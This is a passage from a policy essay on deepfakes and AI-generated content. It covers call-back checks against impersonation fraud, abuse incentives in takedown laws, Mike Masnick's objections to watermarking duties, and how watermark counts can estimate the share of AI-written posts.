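2. The employee finds the finance chief's number in the company's own directory, and doesn't use any number from the message or the call.
3. The employee rings that number and asks the finance chief to confirm the amount and the receiving account.
4. For a large payment, a second employee makes a separate check before approving it.

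The quality of the deepfake makes no difference, because nobody has to judge the video. Even the best commercial video detector on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* was only 78% accurate. The rule also takes little time to follow. An office that checks 300 payments a year, at five minutes each, would spend 25 hours a year on the checks.

Thieves can defeat a call-back if they have taken over the finance chief's phone number or altered the directory. The check also fails if the employee skips it because someone posing as a superior demands secrecy and speed. A company can reduce that risk by requiring the check for everyone, including the chief executive, so no employee has to imply that the boss might be an impostor.

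Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before a transfer, and warn the customer if the names don't match. The warning helps when a criminal sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with a different account number, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

Signed photographs from a newspaper rely on a similar idea, since the reader checks who vouches for the picture. But this kind of verification requires a trusted source to check with, which a viewer who sees a stranger's video of an explosion doesn't have.

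### Objections to rules that avoid detection

People often complain that laws on harm act too late. The woman on the forum may wait two days for the platform to remove her picture, and other people may have saved it by then. Generator bans and call-backs partly address this because they act before the picture exists or anyone sends the money. Labels don't solve the problem either, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

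Offenders are also hard to find. A thief may be abroad, and a forum user may be anonymous. Legislators have responded by placing duties on companies that are easier to find, such as platforms, banks and AI providers. Watermarks could help identify some offenders. Susser and colleagues explain that a provider could mark each user's images or videos with a watermark that identifies the account. But the same watermark would seriously harm privacy, because the provider or a government could use it to trace a dissident's satire.

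Removal on request invites abuse because platforms risk losing more by refusing a valid request than by granting a false one. Suppose a platform expects to pay $53,088 if it wrongly leaves an image up and to lose $50 in goodwill if it wrongly removes one. By the earlier formula, it should remove the image whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds about 0.1%. The Take It Down Act strengthens this incentive by protecting platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

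Removal requests are less open to abuse for intimate images than for political content, because a platform can see whether a picture is intimate. A mayor can't plausibly use the Take It Down Act against a photograph of himself at a podium, but someone could use it against an adult performer who published her own pictures. US copyright law lets people contest a removal and makes those who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. Similar provisions would make the Take It Down Act harder to abuse without requiring anyone to detect AI.

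If a platform required every user to prove their identity, it would have less need to detect bots, but a whistleblower or an abused spouse might stop posting. This problem doesn't arise when an employee calls a finance chief back to confirm a request, since they work for the same company and expect to know each other. The case for verification is therefore strong when someone asks for money or claims a particular identity, but weak for ordinary speech. Some systems can confirm that an account belongs to a real person without revealing that person's name.

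### Masnick's case against marking

Rules on harm may achieve much of what people expect from marking, so it is unclear whether marking is worth having. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that the EU's marking duty targets a threat that never really materialised. In his view, people have correctly recognised most AI-altered content, and the bigger problem is people who blame deepfakes for things they really did.

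Masnick argues that the watermarking duty gives people who are hostile to all AI use a tool for accusing others. A watermark shows only whether someone used AI, not how they used it. Masnick has AI tools review his drafts but doesn't let them write his articles. A writer who works this way could face the same accusation as one who published a chatbot's first answer. Masnick has no sympathy for people who want to avoid watermarks so that they can cheat.

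His claim that deepfakes aren't much of a problem is hard to reconcile with Arup's loss or the images from Grok. But those cases are weak evidence for marking, because many people already knew that Grok had made the images, and thieves who impersonate a finance chief have a strong reason to use a generator that doesn't mark its output.

The best argument for marking is that it provides partial information with little burden on providers or users. The provider already knows that its output is AI-generated, and in Google's test on 20 million chatbot answers, adding a watermark made no significant difference to users' ratings. A mark can be useful even if some attacks remove it. If a picture of an explosion spreads widely and still carries a generator's watermark, a fact-checker can establish within minutes that AI made or altered it.

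This argument is stronger for pictures than for text, since readers can check an article's claims whoever drafted it. Many people also use AI only to edit their own prose, so Masnick's concern about false accusations is stronger for text. The EU Code's limits on who may use text detectors reduce this risk, but they can't stop an employer or editor with access from treating a watermark as proof of cheating.

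### Measuring how much content is AI-made

Some aims do require detection. A government that wants to know how much of a public debate is automated can't learn this from fraud cases or removal requests, because an AI-written post may be lawful and harm nobody.

Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to this purpose than to judging individual items, because faint signals add up across many items. With the two-list watermark described earlier, an AI-written post of 50 tokens contains about 32 favoured tokens, compared with 25 in an unmarked post. That difference is too small to justify accusing anyone. But if a researcher collects 1,000 posts of that length, and 100 of them carry the watermark, the collection will contain about 700 more favoured tokens than expected by chance, a difference of more than six standard deviations. She can then estimate that about 10% of the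 posts are watermarked, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, without knowing which ones.

The calculation assumes that the posts don't copy one another. If hundreds of accounts repeat the same sentence, the calculation counts its chance matches hundreds of times, which can distort the result. The researcher would have to remove duplicates first.

She would also have to allow for AI content without a watermark. If she finds watermarks on 10% of posts, and 80% of AI-written posts carry one, then 12.5% of all posts are AI-written. If only 40% carry one, the true figure is 25%. Susser and colleagues expect fewer people to remove watermarks when nobody faces punishment. That seems right for students and ordinary users, but less so for someone running a covert political campaign, who would still want to hide it. The watermark count is therefore best read as a minimum.

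Access to data is another obstacle. Outside researchers see only what a platform's algorithm shows them, while the platform can sample everything. Some platforms have their own reasons to measure AI-generated content. A music streaming service, for example, may want to know how much AI-generated music is competing with human artists for royalties, and could publish the share in each genre. Other platforms may prefer not to know, so legislators who want reliable figures might have to require platforms to provide them.

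A published count of watermarked text can support a response that accuses nobody. People still have to decide what that response should be, and Susser and colleagues warn that watermarks may become an easy way for policymakers to look responsive. When AI-written submissions overwhelmed the moderators of a leading preprint site, where scientists post papers before publication, the site stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that hadn't yet passed peer review. It relied on its own impressions of the growth in AI writing, and a watermark count could have provided firmer evidence. The site also began banning authors whose papers cited sources that AI had invented, which caused a controversy because it singles people out.
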